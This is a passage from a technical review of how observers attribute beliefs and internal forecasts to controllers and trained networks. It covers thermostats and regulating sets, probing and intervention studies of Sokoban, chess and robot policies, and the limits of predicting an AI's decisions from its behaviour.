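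The coin machine takes no actions. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a stricter definition for devices that do. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state directly. The observer chooses a POMDP, including its rewards. The beliefs attributed to the device must then follow Bayes' rule exactly, and every action must be optimal for those beliefs and rewards.

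Biehl and Virgo's example is a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability of the first of two hidden states. The machine takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. At 0.5, it takes action 2, and if it then receives input 1, the number changes to 0.648, which is what Bayes' rule gives under the model the observer attributes to the machine. The machine's actions are also optimal for the rewards the observer attributes to it, although it never receives any.

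The attributed beliefs must be consistent but needn't be true, because whether an interpretation passes depends only on the device and the chosen POMDP, which may be quite different from the device's real surroundings. The optimality condition is also easy to satisfy if the observer can choose any rewards, since every action is optimal when the reward is the same whatever happens.

### Beliefs for any successful controller

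*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret every successful controller as having beliefs about its environment. The theorem covers systems without randomness that change in discrete steps. The beliefs the observer attributes are sets of possibilities without probabilities.

For example, a thermostat might control a room whose temperature is always a whole number of degrees from 18 to 22. Its sensor reports "cold" up to 20 and "warm" above that. The thermostat is a reactive controller whose only state is its last reading. It heats the room by one degree if that reading is "cold" and cools it by one degree if "warm", then takes a new reading.

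| Reading and temperature | Action | Next reading and temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, 18 | Heat | Cold, 19 |
| Cold, 19 | Heat | Cold, 20 |
| Cold, 20 | Heat | Warm, 21 |
| Warm, 21 | Cool | Cold, 20 |
| Warm, 22 | Cool | Warm, 21 |

A set of these combinations is *forward-closed* if the system can never leave it. "Cold, 20" and "warm, 21" form a forward-closed set, because each leads to the other. All five combinations together form another. "Cold, 18" doesn't form one by itself, because it leads to "cold, 19".

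The observer also chooses a *good set*, which contains every combination that counts as success. A controller is a *good regulator* if some nonempty forward-closed set lies entirely within the good set. Virgo and colleagues call such a set a *regulating set*. If success means a temperature of 20 or 21, the set of two combinations qualifies. If any temperature from 18 to 22 counts as success, the set of five qualifies too. Success can also concern the controller's own state, as when an animal regulates its body temperature.

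The observer can read beliefs directly from a regulating set R. If the controller is in state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that accompany x in R:

ψ(x) = all y for which (x, y) is in R

To count as beliefs, these sets have to change sensibly. If someone knows that the temperature is in ψ(x) and what the thermostat does next, they can use the new reading to work out which temperatures are still possible. In a *consistent belief map*, the belief for the new reading includes all of these temperatures. It may also include others, which Virgo and colleagues treat as forgetting.

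The proof that ψ is consistent takes only a few steps:

1. Take any state x of the controller, and any y in ψ(x). By definition, the pair (x, y) is in R.
2. The controller acts, the environment changes to y′, and the new reading puts the controller in state x′.
3. R is forward-closed, so (x′, y′) is also in R.
4. Therefore y′ is in ψ(x′).

This holds for every y that the old belief allowed, so the new belief includes everything that could have happened. The same reasoning works in reverse, so R is forward-closed exactly when ψ is consistent. Since R lies within the good set, the controller also "believes" at every step that it is succeeding.

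### One thermostat, two sets of beliefs

The two regulating sets give the thermostat different beliefs:

| Regulating set | "Cold" means | "Warm" means |
|---|---|---|
| Two combinations | 20 | 21 |
| Five combinations | 18, 19 or 20 | 21 or 22 |

The second map depends on forgetting. Suppose the thermostat believes that the temperature is 18, 19 or 20, heats the room and gets another cold reading. Someone keeping track would conclude that the temperature is now 19 or 20. The thermostat can't record this, because its state after one cold reading is the same as after two. The map therefore has to add 18 back to the possibilities.

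The first map involves no forgetting. If we take the real room as the model and require exact updating, as Biehl and Virgo do, it is the only map that meets this requirement. It also meets their optimality condition if the reward is 1 when the temperature is 20 or 21 and 0 otherwise, because heating at 20 and cooling at 21 keeps the room in that range.

The maps also imply different things about the future. Under the first map, a cold reading means the temperature will next be 21 and the sensor will report "warm", after which the room will alternate between 20 and 21. Under the second, the next temperature could be 19, 20 or 21, and the next reading could be "cold" or "warm". Both maps imply that the temperature will be 20 or 21 from the second step onwards, but only the first implies which it will be at each step.

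If the room is really at 18, the first map gives the thermostat a false belief and a false forecast of "warm", since the next reading is "cold". The map is still consistent, because consistency requires nothing after a reading that the belief ruled out. The first map's beliefs are true from the time the temperature reaches 20, while the second map's are true throughout.

Neither map contains a forecast, since ψ covers only the current temperature. To get one, the observer has to add the fact that heating raises the temperature by one degree. That fact belongs to the observer's model of the room and isn't stored in the thermostat, so the thermostat's forecasts are at most recoverable predictions.

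### Doorstops and detectives

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks without any apparent model. Virgo and colleagues reconcile these agents with their theorem by allowing the attributed model to be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state but still holds a door open. Its regulating set could be complicated if it takes account of draughts and passers-by, but the doorstop always "believes" the same thing, that the door is in one of the states from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues don't think we have to take this interpretation seriously.

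The robot whose only instruction is to go left is in a similar position. Suppose success means getting a parcel every day. If the left door stays shut every fifth day, the robot has no regulating set, so an observer cannot use the theorem to attribute beliefs to it. If the left door always opens, the same robot, with no internal change, is a good regulator, and an observer can say it believes that the left door will open every day.

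An observer can give the thermostat a trivial interpretation too. If every temperature from 18 to 22 counts as success, one consistent map assigns both readings the same belief, that the temperature is somewhere from 18 to 22. For any device, if the observer counts every possible state as good, the device can't fail, and the theorem lets the observer ascribe to it beliefs that rule nothing out.

At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues imagine a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. The detective's state changes with the evidence and affects what evidence turns up next, so they expect the attributed beliefs to reflect what the detective really knows. They call the detective highly *intertwined* with the environment but don't define a measure of this. They suggest that numerical scores might one day show that some interpretations are better than others.

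Baltieri and colleagues do define a trivial model for their own framework. A model is trivial if the system splits into two parts that don't affect each other and the model describes only one of them, so the model's state reveals nothing about the other part. The definition doesn't allow for degrees of triviality.

A simple measure would be how far the controller's state narrows down the possibilities. The doorstop's state doesn't narrow them at all. On the thermostat's first map, a reading reduces two possible temperatures to one, and on the second it reduces five to two or three. But the result depends on which regulating set the observer chose, and a wall thermometer would score at least as well as the thermostat although it controls nothing. Millhouse's test doesn't solve the problem either. It favours interpretations that a short program can carry out, and a very short program can carry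 out "it always believes the door will stay open".

### What the observer chooses

Virgo and colleagues hold that a model is part of a stance an observer can take, in Dennett's sense, and not a property of the system alone. The observer decides what to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it is supposed to be doing it. For example, a thermostat wired backwards cools a cold room and heats a warm one. The thermostat has no regulating set if success means 20 or 21 degrees, but it is a good regulator for an observer who decides it is trying to reach 18 or 22.

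Virgo and colleagues also say that the choice of interpretation isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. These two views are compatible. An observer could assign sets of temperatures to the two readings in 1,023 ways, excluding the one that assigns no temperatures to either. If heating has no effect at 22 degrees and cooling has none at 18, only 55 of these assignments are consistent with how the thermostat and room behave. Only 6 of the 55 also respect the sensor's threshold. No observer who uses the real room as the model can consistently take "cold" to mean 18 and "warm" to mean 22, because a room at 18 heats to 19 and still reads "cold".

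The thermostat and the room determine which maps pass, but not which of those maps to use. Virgo and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask which interpretation is correct, unless the question is about something outside the system, such as what its designer intended. Opening the thermostat wouldn't settle the matter, because it contains only a two-position switch, which both maps already account for.

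## Do networks trained without a model form predictions internally?

A trained network contains far more than a thermostat's two-position switch, so researchers may learn more by looking inside it. They search for an internal forecast by *probing* the network for information about a future event, and use *intervention* to test whether that information affects what the network does.

### Probing and intervention

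When a network processes an input, each of its units produces a number, its *activation*. Probing means training a small readout, the *probe*, to predict something from these activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an engineer records the activations of the robot with the camera whenever it reaches the fork, and notes whether the left door then opens. If a probe can learn to predict from the activations whether the door will open, the activations carry information about whether it will.

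The main objection to probing is that the probe, not the network, may be making the prediction. If the network only registers the light under the left door, the probe can learn from the engineer's notes how the light is connected to the door. It will then predict the door well even though the network represents only the present.

To check whether the probe is making the prediction itself, researchers can train the same kind of probe on the raw input or on an untrained copy of the network. If those probes do just as well, the training has added nothing. But the comparison doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose a light signals that a door will open. A simple probe may fail on the raw image because it can't pick out the light among thousands of pixels, yet still be able to predict that the door will open once the network has found the light. The objection is weakest when the probe is too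 simple to work out the future from the present.

Probes can also exploit shortcuts. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), a study of robot policies, notes that a probe might predict success by recognising the task or how much time has passed, so it compares moments from the same task at the same elapsed time. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) points out that a probe can score well partly because the agent keeps its environment in a small set of states.

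Intervention means changing the activations and watching what the system does. Researchers can set activations to zero (*ablation*), replace them with activations from a different input (*patching*) or add a chosen pattern to them (*steering*). If the robot turns right when the engineer suppresses the light signal, the signal influences its action. This doesn't show that the signal is a forecast, since suppressing a unit that only triggers a left turn could have the same effect. Researchers also need to try random changes of the same size, as *When Does Reward Teach State?* does, because a large enough disturbance can change almost any action.

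### Filling in missing observations

*Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) gave early evidence that a network can learn to forecast without being trained to forecast. The researchers hid the environment from an agent for much of its training. At each step, the agent received the real observation with a fixed probability, and otherwise received the output of a second network, which took in the previous observation, real or generated, and the agent's last action. The researchers trained both networks only to increase reward, and never scored the second one on whether its output matched reality.

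One task was to swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart and then balance it. The agent managed this with 10% of the real observations, and about half the time with 5%. To see what the second network had learned, Freeman and colleagues used it as a simulator. They trained new policies entirely inside it and tested them on the original task. When the first agent had received about 3% to 5% of the real observations, some of the new policies could swing up the pole and balance it for a short time. When the first agent had received most of the observations, it didn't need the second network, and that network never learned how the pole moves.

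The forecasts were accurate only where accuracy helped the agent perform its task. In one of the learned simulators, the pole balanced at a slant. In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical second network reliably predicted the results of moves down and to the right, but not up and to the left. Freeman and colleagues point out that if the pole starts upright, an almost arbitrarily wrong model can still produce a controller that keeps it upright. An agent with a single goal can therefore succeed with a very poor model, which helps explain why Richens and colleagues need many goals to recover an accurate one.

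The experiment's design already provided for forecasts, because the second network's output replaced the next observation. The result shows that reward can train such a component to forecast, but not that an ordinary network would develop a forecasting component. The agent was also not strictly reactive, because the generated observations carried information from one step to the next.

### Memory that matches Bayesian beliefs

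A *recurrent* network feeds some of its activity back into itself at the next step, which gives it a memory. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega and colleagues (2019) argued that training such a network on many related tasks pushes its memory towards the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Suppose an agent chooses between slot machines whose chances of paying out vary from game to game, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After three wins in four pulls of one machine, the ideal reasoner gives it a chance of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3, of paying out next time. An agent that forgets its wins and losses can't make this forecast, and will choose worse machines on average.

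Mikulik and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in *Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-optimal Agents*, using prediction tasks and games like this one. The trained networks behaved much like the ideal players, and the internal states of the two corresponded closely enough that one could approximately simulate the other.

Observers could interpret the coin machine of Virgo and colleagues as starting from quite different beliefs. For a trained agent, the mix of games in its training gives observers a reason to prefer one starting belief. But a strictly reactive policy can't hold beliefs of this kind.

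### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must push every box on a grid onto a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned through model-free training to solve 97.3% of new levels. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them three times before each move.

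Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square: from which side the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction the next box would leave it. They scored the probes with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Probes that read only one square's numbers in the second layer scored 0.91 to 0.93 for each direction a box might move, while probes that read the raw contents of the square and its eight neighbours scored only 0.40 to 0.42. A probe with 160 parameters that reads a single square's numbers seems unlikely to be working out a route across the board itself.

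For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels the choice was about where the agent walked, and in another 200 it was about where it pushed a box. Left alone, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added patterns from the probes to the network's activations. One pattern marked squares on the short route with "never again", and another marked the first step of the long route with its direction. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with random patterns of similar size:

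| Layer edited | Walking, probe pattern | Walking, random pattern | Pushing, probe pattern | Pushing, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan the probes read out also changed to follow the long route. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, its plans became more accurate and it solved more of the difficult levels.

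Some guesses about what the network represents were wrong. Bush and colleagues used probes to predict which action the agent would take up to ten steps later. Even with a whole layer's activations, these probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network seems to store its plan as a route on the grid rather than as a timed list of actions. In a small version of Pac-Man, probes found little sign of the agent's whole future route, but they could predict which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps.

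*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. The network's plan can be read without a probe from groups of activations called path channels. A high value at a square means that a box there will move in that channel's direction. The network's weights extend these values one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. The weights therefore represent where each move leads, which is part of a transition model. Sokoban involves no chance, so each transition probability is 0 or 1.

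Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next action, editing the channels for its own movement worked 53% of the time, while edits based on earlier probes worked 21% of the time. They explain that the probes had also picked up activations that correlate with the plan but don't influence the action. Even an accurate probe can therefore be a poor guide to what drives behaviour.

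These forecasts are largely about the agent's own behaviour. "A box will leave this square to the right" is a prediction about the environment, but it comes true only because the agent will push the box.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

The Sokoban network keeps its plan from one move to the next, so its policy isn't reactive. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary results for another Sokoban network, which has 24 blocks of layers and no memory and learned by the same model-free method. Probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's own movements up to about the sixteenth. The network had formed a workable plan by the tenth block in only two of the four example levels. Editing the first block was very effective at changing the agent's route, even though probes were more accurate in later blocks. This is direct evidence that a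 strictly reactive policy can acquire internal forecasts through model-free training, but it comes from one network playing one game.

In a more detailed study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines its network with a tree search. They removed the search and adjusted the network to use only the current position, which made it strictly reactive. But the network had learned to copy the results of tree searches that used the rules of chess as a model. The study is therefore evidence about what a network can do in a single pass, not about what model-free training produces.

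Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In one of their positions, White can win only by moving a knight to the square g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, ran the network on the changed version, and copied its activations for one square into the run on the original.

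If the network looks ahead, the square where White's next move will land, h4 in the example, should affect its choice of the current move, and it did. Replacing that square's activations in the tenth layer typically had an effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than h4, the current move's square and the altered square, the most influential had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

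The network passes information between squares through about 1.5 million numbers called attention weights. One of these carries information from the square of the next move back to the square of the current one, from h4 to g6 in the example. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero cut the correct move's probability by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple probe on the network also identified White's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy.

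The squares involved in Black's reply were not as important, perhaps because the reply is usually obvious. The study is therefore better evidence that the network represents its own next move than that it forecasts its opponent's reply. The puzzles were also unusually tactical, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this behavior varies greatly with the position.

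### Robots that navigate and handle objects

Real robots have to deal with noise, delay and partial views. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) analyses 262 trips by a wheeled robot with a recurrent network trained in a simulator by a model-free method. The robot reached its goal in 92.5% of real tests when the simulator had reproduced how it really speeds up and slows down, but in only 10% when the simulated robot had changed speed instantly.

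Janny and colleagues asked whether the network predicts the robot's motion and then corrects the prediction using its sensors. In simulation, they changed how the robot responded to commands or added errors to its position readings. The network trained with realistic motion coped well with the changed responses but badly with the errors, which suggests that it relies heavily on its sensors to correct its predictions. They conclude that the network learns a model of the robot's motion, and report that its memory holds fairly precise plans over a limited distance. However, training also taught the network directly to estimate where the goal lay relative to the robot, so not everything in that memory is a by-product of learning from reward.

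*Vision-language-action models* take an instruction and a current camera image and output movements for a robot. Those without memory are goal-conditioned reactive policies. There is good evidence that these models encode the present. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that linear probes explained 81% to 100% of the variation in the robot's position and less of the variation in its actions.

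Evidence that these networks represent the future is weaker. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate demonstrations. They trained probes to predict how the model's initial encoding of the scene would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Probes on the model's later layers did better than probes on the initial encoding for every time span and every set of tasks. Of the 128 probes on later layers, 123 had some predictive power. Four of the five that had none were predicting one step ahead from the deepest layer tested.

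Molinari and colleagues argue that the comparison with the initial encoding shows that the prediction comes from the model, not the probe. But the later layers also compute the robot's next action. If a probe can detect from them that the arm is about to move left, it can be trained to predict how the scene will change. The result is therefore consistent with both a model that forecasts the scene and one that only chooses an action.

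*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that existing probes of these models mostly measure current quantities. It proposes a test in which the researcher supplies a possible sequence of actions and checks whether the model's activations are enough to predict the outcome. A probe could not pass this test just by reading off the action the model has chosen, although the probe itself might still learn some of the dynamics.

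A policy's training targets also affect how easily a probe can find information about the future. *AdaPolicy* (2026) describes a policy that learns to predict its next group of actions as well as the current one. Linear probes recovered future information from it more accurately than from a version without this extra training, or from one that learned to predict features of future images. According to *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), other recent designs add an explicit world model to try to overcome the limitations of reactive policies, so their designers are evidently not relying on action training to produce good enough forecasts.

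### Do layers and repeated steps still count as reacting?

The table sorts these systems by whether they carry information from one input to the next:

| System | Memory between inputs | Training | Evidence of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network with 24 blocks | None | Reward | Probes and interventions, preliminary |
| Chess network | None | Copying tree searches | Probes and interventions |
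| OpenVLA | None | Copying demonstrations | Probes |
| Freeman and colleagues' agents | Generated observations | Reward | Performance and comparison with real observations |
| Recurrent Sokoban networks | Yes | Reward | Probes, interventions and analysis of weights |
| Navigation robot | Yes | Reward, plus estimates of the goal's position | Probes and tests with altered motion |

All three systems without memory are deep networks. Depth doesn't give a policy memory, since a deep network is still a fixed rule from inputs to actions that someone could in principle write out as an enormous table. But its layers run one after another, so it can carry out several steps of computation before it acts. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested the chess network by playing the move it ranked highest after each of its 15 layers. Its rating rose from 609 after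 the first layer to 2268 after the last.

A reactive policy, as defined at the start, also doesn't search before it acts. A network that follows one line of play in its layers looks ahead without searching, but one that compares several lines, as Cruz's results suggest, is doing something close to a search. It is still reactive from the outside, because its action depends only on the current position, but it would be misleading to say that it only reacts if that means it considers no outcomes.

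Repeated internal steps don't necessarily add memory. The recurrent Sokoban network updates its activations three times before each move. If it erased them after every move, it would be equivalent to a deeper network that used the same weights several times. But the activations carry over to the next move, so the network isn't reactive.

Some agents can also choose to spend time thinking. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) proves in a simple theoretical setting that choosing to think is equivalent to improving the policy by one step before acting. Such an agent must store the result of its thinking, so its next action depends on more than the current input from its environment.

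### When internal forecasts fail

An internal forecast can be correct and still not determine the action. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 chess puzzles in which the network had the right move at an intermediate layer but output a different one. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the network still represented its winning next move and that this information still affected its output. Probes could identify the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solves. In 97% of cases, the network's estimate of its chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

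Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, but the network's last layers shift towards safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network just before its final layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Such positions probably never occurred in training. If they had, the training method would have put an average of 93% of the weight on the correct move. An observer who looked only at the middle layers would predict the wrong move, but would wrongly conclude from the final move alone that the network had missed the winning line.

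Other forecasts go wrong when conditions differ from training, or when the agent goes too long without new information. In a driving game, Freeman and colleagues' second network predicted a bend that wasn't there, and corrected itself only when the agent next received a real image. Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network was trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the weights that extend its plans 1.4 times stronger, which kept longer routes stable. But Bush and colleagues show examples in which their agent adapts its internal plan to unfamiliar conditions, such as extra boxes or walls that appear and disappear.

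### Is testing by intervention circular?

In response to calls for this kind of evidence, Richens and colleagues argue that testing for a world model by intervention risks circularity. To judge whether an edit has changed a forecast, a researcher has to know how an agent with the new forecast would act. That means assuming that the agent acts sensibly on its forecasts, which is part of what the test should establish. If the behaviour doesn't change as expected, the researcher can always say that the edit missed the forecast.

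The Sokoban experiments reduce this risk but don't remove it. Bush and colleagues worked out what each pattern meant from unedited runs, chose in advance which route would count as success, and compared the results with those of random edits. Even so, marking a route "never again" might have the same effect on the network as putting a wall across it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that obstacles do produce negative values in the channels that hold the plan. The agent would take the long route whether the edit meant that it will not go the short way or that the short way is blocked, and only the first is a forecast. The reason to prefer the first reading is that the same pattern predicts where the agent will go in unedited runs.

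## Do attributed beliefs predict behaviour in new situations?

An observer can also test an attribution without examining the network, by using it to predict something the system hasn't done yet. Suppose the robot at the fork has gone left every day. One observer attributes this to a belief that the left door is more likely to open, and another notes only that the robot always goes left. Both descriptions fit the record, but they lead to different predictions about what the robot will do after it sees somebody bolt the left door.

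### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a calculation. A *device* description lists the system's response to each input. An *agent* description gives the system a goal and predicts the actions that would achieve it. The observer starts by treating the two kinds of description as equally likely, works out how probable each makes the observed actions, and applies Bayes' rule:

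P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / (P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device))

Each side of the comparison is a weighted mixture of many specific descriptions, and the observer chooses the weights in advance. The observer therefore gains nothing by inventing a goal afterwards to fit what happened, as one could for Dennett's lectern.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their device descriptions, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is in the cell in front of it. That gives 24 situations and 4²⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) possible rules. In their agent descriptions, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes.

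| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The agent description still fits the slow route to the blue balloon better than the device description does, because the balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions predict the route even less well. Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description fit this path better if agents had to keep a single goal, but the agent description fit much better if they could switch goals. Whether a path is better described as an agent's therefore depends on which agents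 the observer considers.

At the fork, a goal and a list of reactions predict the robot's behaviour equally well. The robot faces one situation with two actions, and its possible goals are the two parcels. After n left turns in a row, the formulas of Orseau and colleagues give the record a probability of 1/(n + 1) under either description, so the probability that the robot is an agent stays at 50% however long the observer watches. A goal does better than a list of reactions only when it predicts behaviour in situations that the list would have to cover separately. For example, if the triangle is heading for the magenta balloon, the observer can predict its turns in a corridor it has never entered.

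Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case too, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They think there is a strong case for describing the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo as an agent, even when it plays without search and is entirely reactive. As with the searchless chess networks, stating its goal takes far fewer words than describing its mechanism.

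As in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity, a difficulty arises if the observer weights descriptions by the length of the program that produces them. A device description can include a general program for pursuing goals, so the agent description's advantage over it can't exceed a fixed amount, however much behaviour the observer sees. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well as length, which greatly weakens this effect. Every agent in their experiments knew the layout of the grid, so the results are evidence about goals combined with true beliefs and don't show how to choose between different beliefs.

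### Two models of the same patients

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer could predict if a system chose its actions using an internal model. They assume it has a *structural causal model*, a set of variables and equations, like those of Halpern and Piermont, that gives the results of setting a variable from outside. They define a belief as any probability statement derived from this model, such as "if I give this treatment, the patient will recover with probability 0.8". The model only has to match the system's behaviour, so these are as-if beliefs.

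A system is *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision there. An observer who also knows these results wants to predict the system's decision after the environment changes. The system is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision because no internal model that fits the evidence would make it the best one. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

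Their main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to make as many patients as possible recover. Blood pressure, which is at level 0 or level 1, also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. The AI is now going to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type, first normally and then under two possible internal models of what the drug does:

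| Type | Normal blood pressure | Works normally | Works with the drug, model 1 | Works with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | Level 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Level 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | Level 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | B | A |

Without the drug, 40% of patients recover with A and 60% with B, so the AI prescribes B. Both models fit everything the observer has seen. With the drug, model 1 gives recovery rates of 20% for A and 80% for B, while model 2 gives 80% for A and 40% for B. An AI with model 1 would keep prescribing B, and one with model 2 would switch to A.

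The models can differ because types 2, 3 and 5, who make up 60% of patients, never had blood pressure at level 1 in the observer's data. The observer knows only how the other 40% respond at that level. Among them, B works for everyone and A for half, which gives B an advantage of 0.2 across the whole population. Types 2, 3 and 5 could raise or lower that advantage by up to 0.6, so the AI could believe it is anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

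Bellot and colleagues express this as two worst cases. B's advantage over A is at least −0.4, and A's over B is at least −0.8. The observer can rule out one treatment only if the other's worst case is above zero. Neither is, so the AI is not even weakly predictable. Suppose instead that a share p of patients had blood pressure at level 1, and that B still worked for all of these patients and A for half of them. B's worst case would then be 0.5p − (1 − p), and the observer could rule out A if p were more than two-thirds.

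This example resembles the problem of fitting beliefs to choices, except that the observer already knows the AI's goal and assumes the AI has learned the effects of both treatments correctly. The remaining uncertainty is about why the treatments work, which matters only when somebody changes the patients' blood pressure.

### Which assumptions narrow the prediction

Bellot and colleagues recalculate the worst cases under weaker assumptions:

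| Assumption | B's advantage is at least | A's advantage is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded AI, blood pressure fixed at level 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| As above, but the AI's probabilities may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| As in the first row, but the AI pursues its own measure of health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Grounded AI, with an unknown change that puts 90% of patients at level 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
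| Grounded AI, with a completely unknown change | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the AI's probabilities are within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the true ones. In the third, the AI's own measure counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients that the official measure counts as healthy. If the observer knew nothing about how the two measures were related, both limits would be −1. Recovery rates run from 0 to 1, so a limit of −1 means the observer has learned nothing. Bellot and colleagues prove that this always happens when the observer knows which part of the environment has changed but nothing about how.

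More experience can narrow the range. If the AI is also grounded in environments where someone has already fixed some of the relevant variables, the observer can combine the evidence from all the environments. Causal assumptions can also narrow the range. Suppose doctors have recorded another variable, and no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery among patients with the same value of that variable. The limits are then closer together than those given by −0.4 and −0.8.

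Some beliefs are harder to infer. On one account, a decision is fair to a patient if the same patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. If 60% of one group recover with B, a grounded AI might believe that none of these patients would have recovered as members of the other group, or that all of them would have. It could therefore believe that their recovery rate would have differed by anything from −0.6 to 0.4. Whatever the actual recovery rate, this range includes zero and has a width of 1. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour that the AI believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are even roughly fair.

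Behaviour limits an AI's beliefs about harm but doesn't determine them either. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as harmful to someone who would have been better off under a default decision. Suppose A is the default. Given the overall recovery rates, the 40% of patients who recover with A might all recover with B too, so the AI could believe that B harms nobody. But they might instead be the same 40% for whom B fails, so the AI could also believe that B harms 40% of patients.

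### Adapting to many changes

An observer who has seen the system adapt to enough changes in its environment can work out its whole causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* for agents that face a single decision. A later theorem by Richens and colleagues varies the agent's goal instead of its environment.

In the earlier example where only one of the doors opens each day, light shows under the left door on 90% of left days and 20% of right days. If 40% of days are left days, the chance of a left day when there is light is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, so a robot that sees the light goes left. Two robots can both behave this way but have different models of how the light and the door are connected. Suppose both are then told that the light is stuck on. If a robot's model is that people in the room switch on the light, the light is no longer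 evidence of which door will open, and the robot should go right because 60% of days are right days. If its model is that the light makes the door open, it should still go left.

The proof also uses random mixtures of changes to measure probabilities. With the light still stuck on, the observer tells the robot that there is a chance r that somebody has propped the left door open and locked the right one. The chance of success on the left is r + 0.4(1 − r). When r is 1/6, this reaches 0.5 and equals the chance on the right, so a robot with a correct model should switch from right to left there. An observer who sees it switch at 1/6 can infer that it gives the left door a 40% chance of success when neither door has been tampered with.

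Richens and Everitt need several conditions:

- the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment;
- the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and the best decision depends on the environment;
- the agent knows which change has occurred, but doesn't retrain;
- after every change in a large set, its expected reward is within some amount δ of the best possible.

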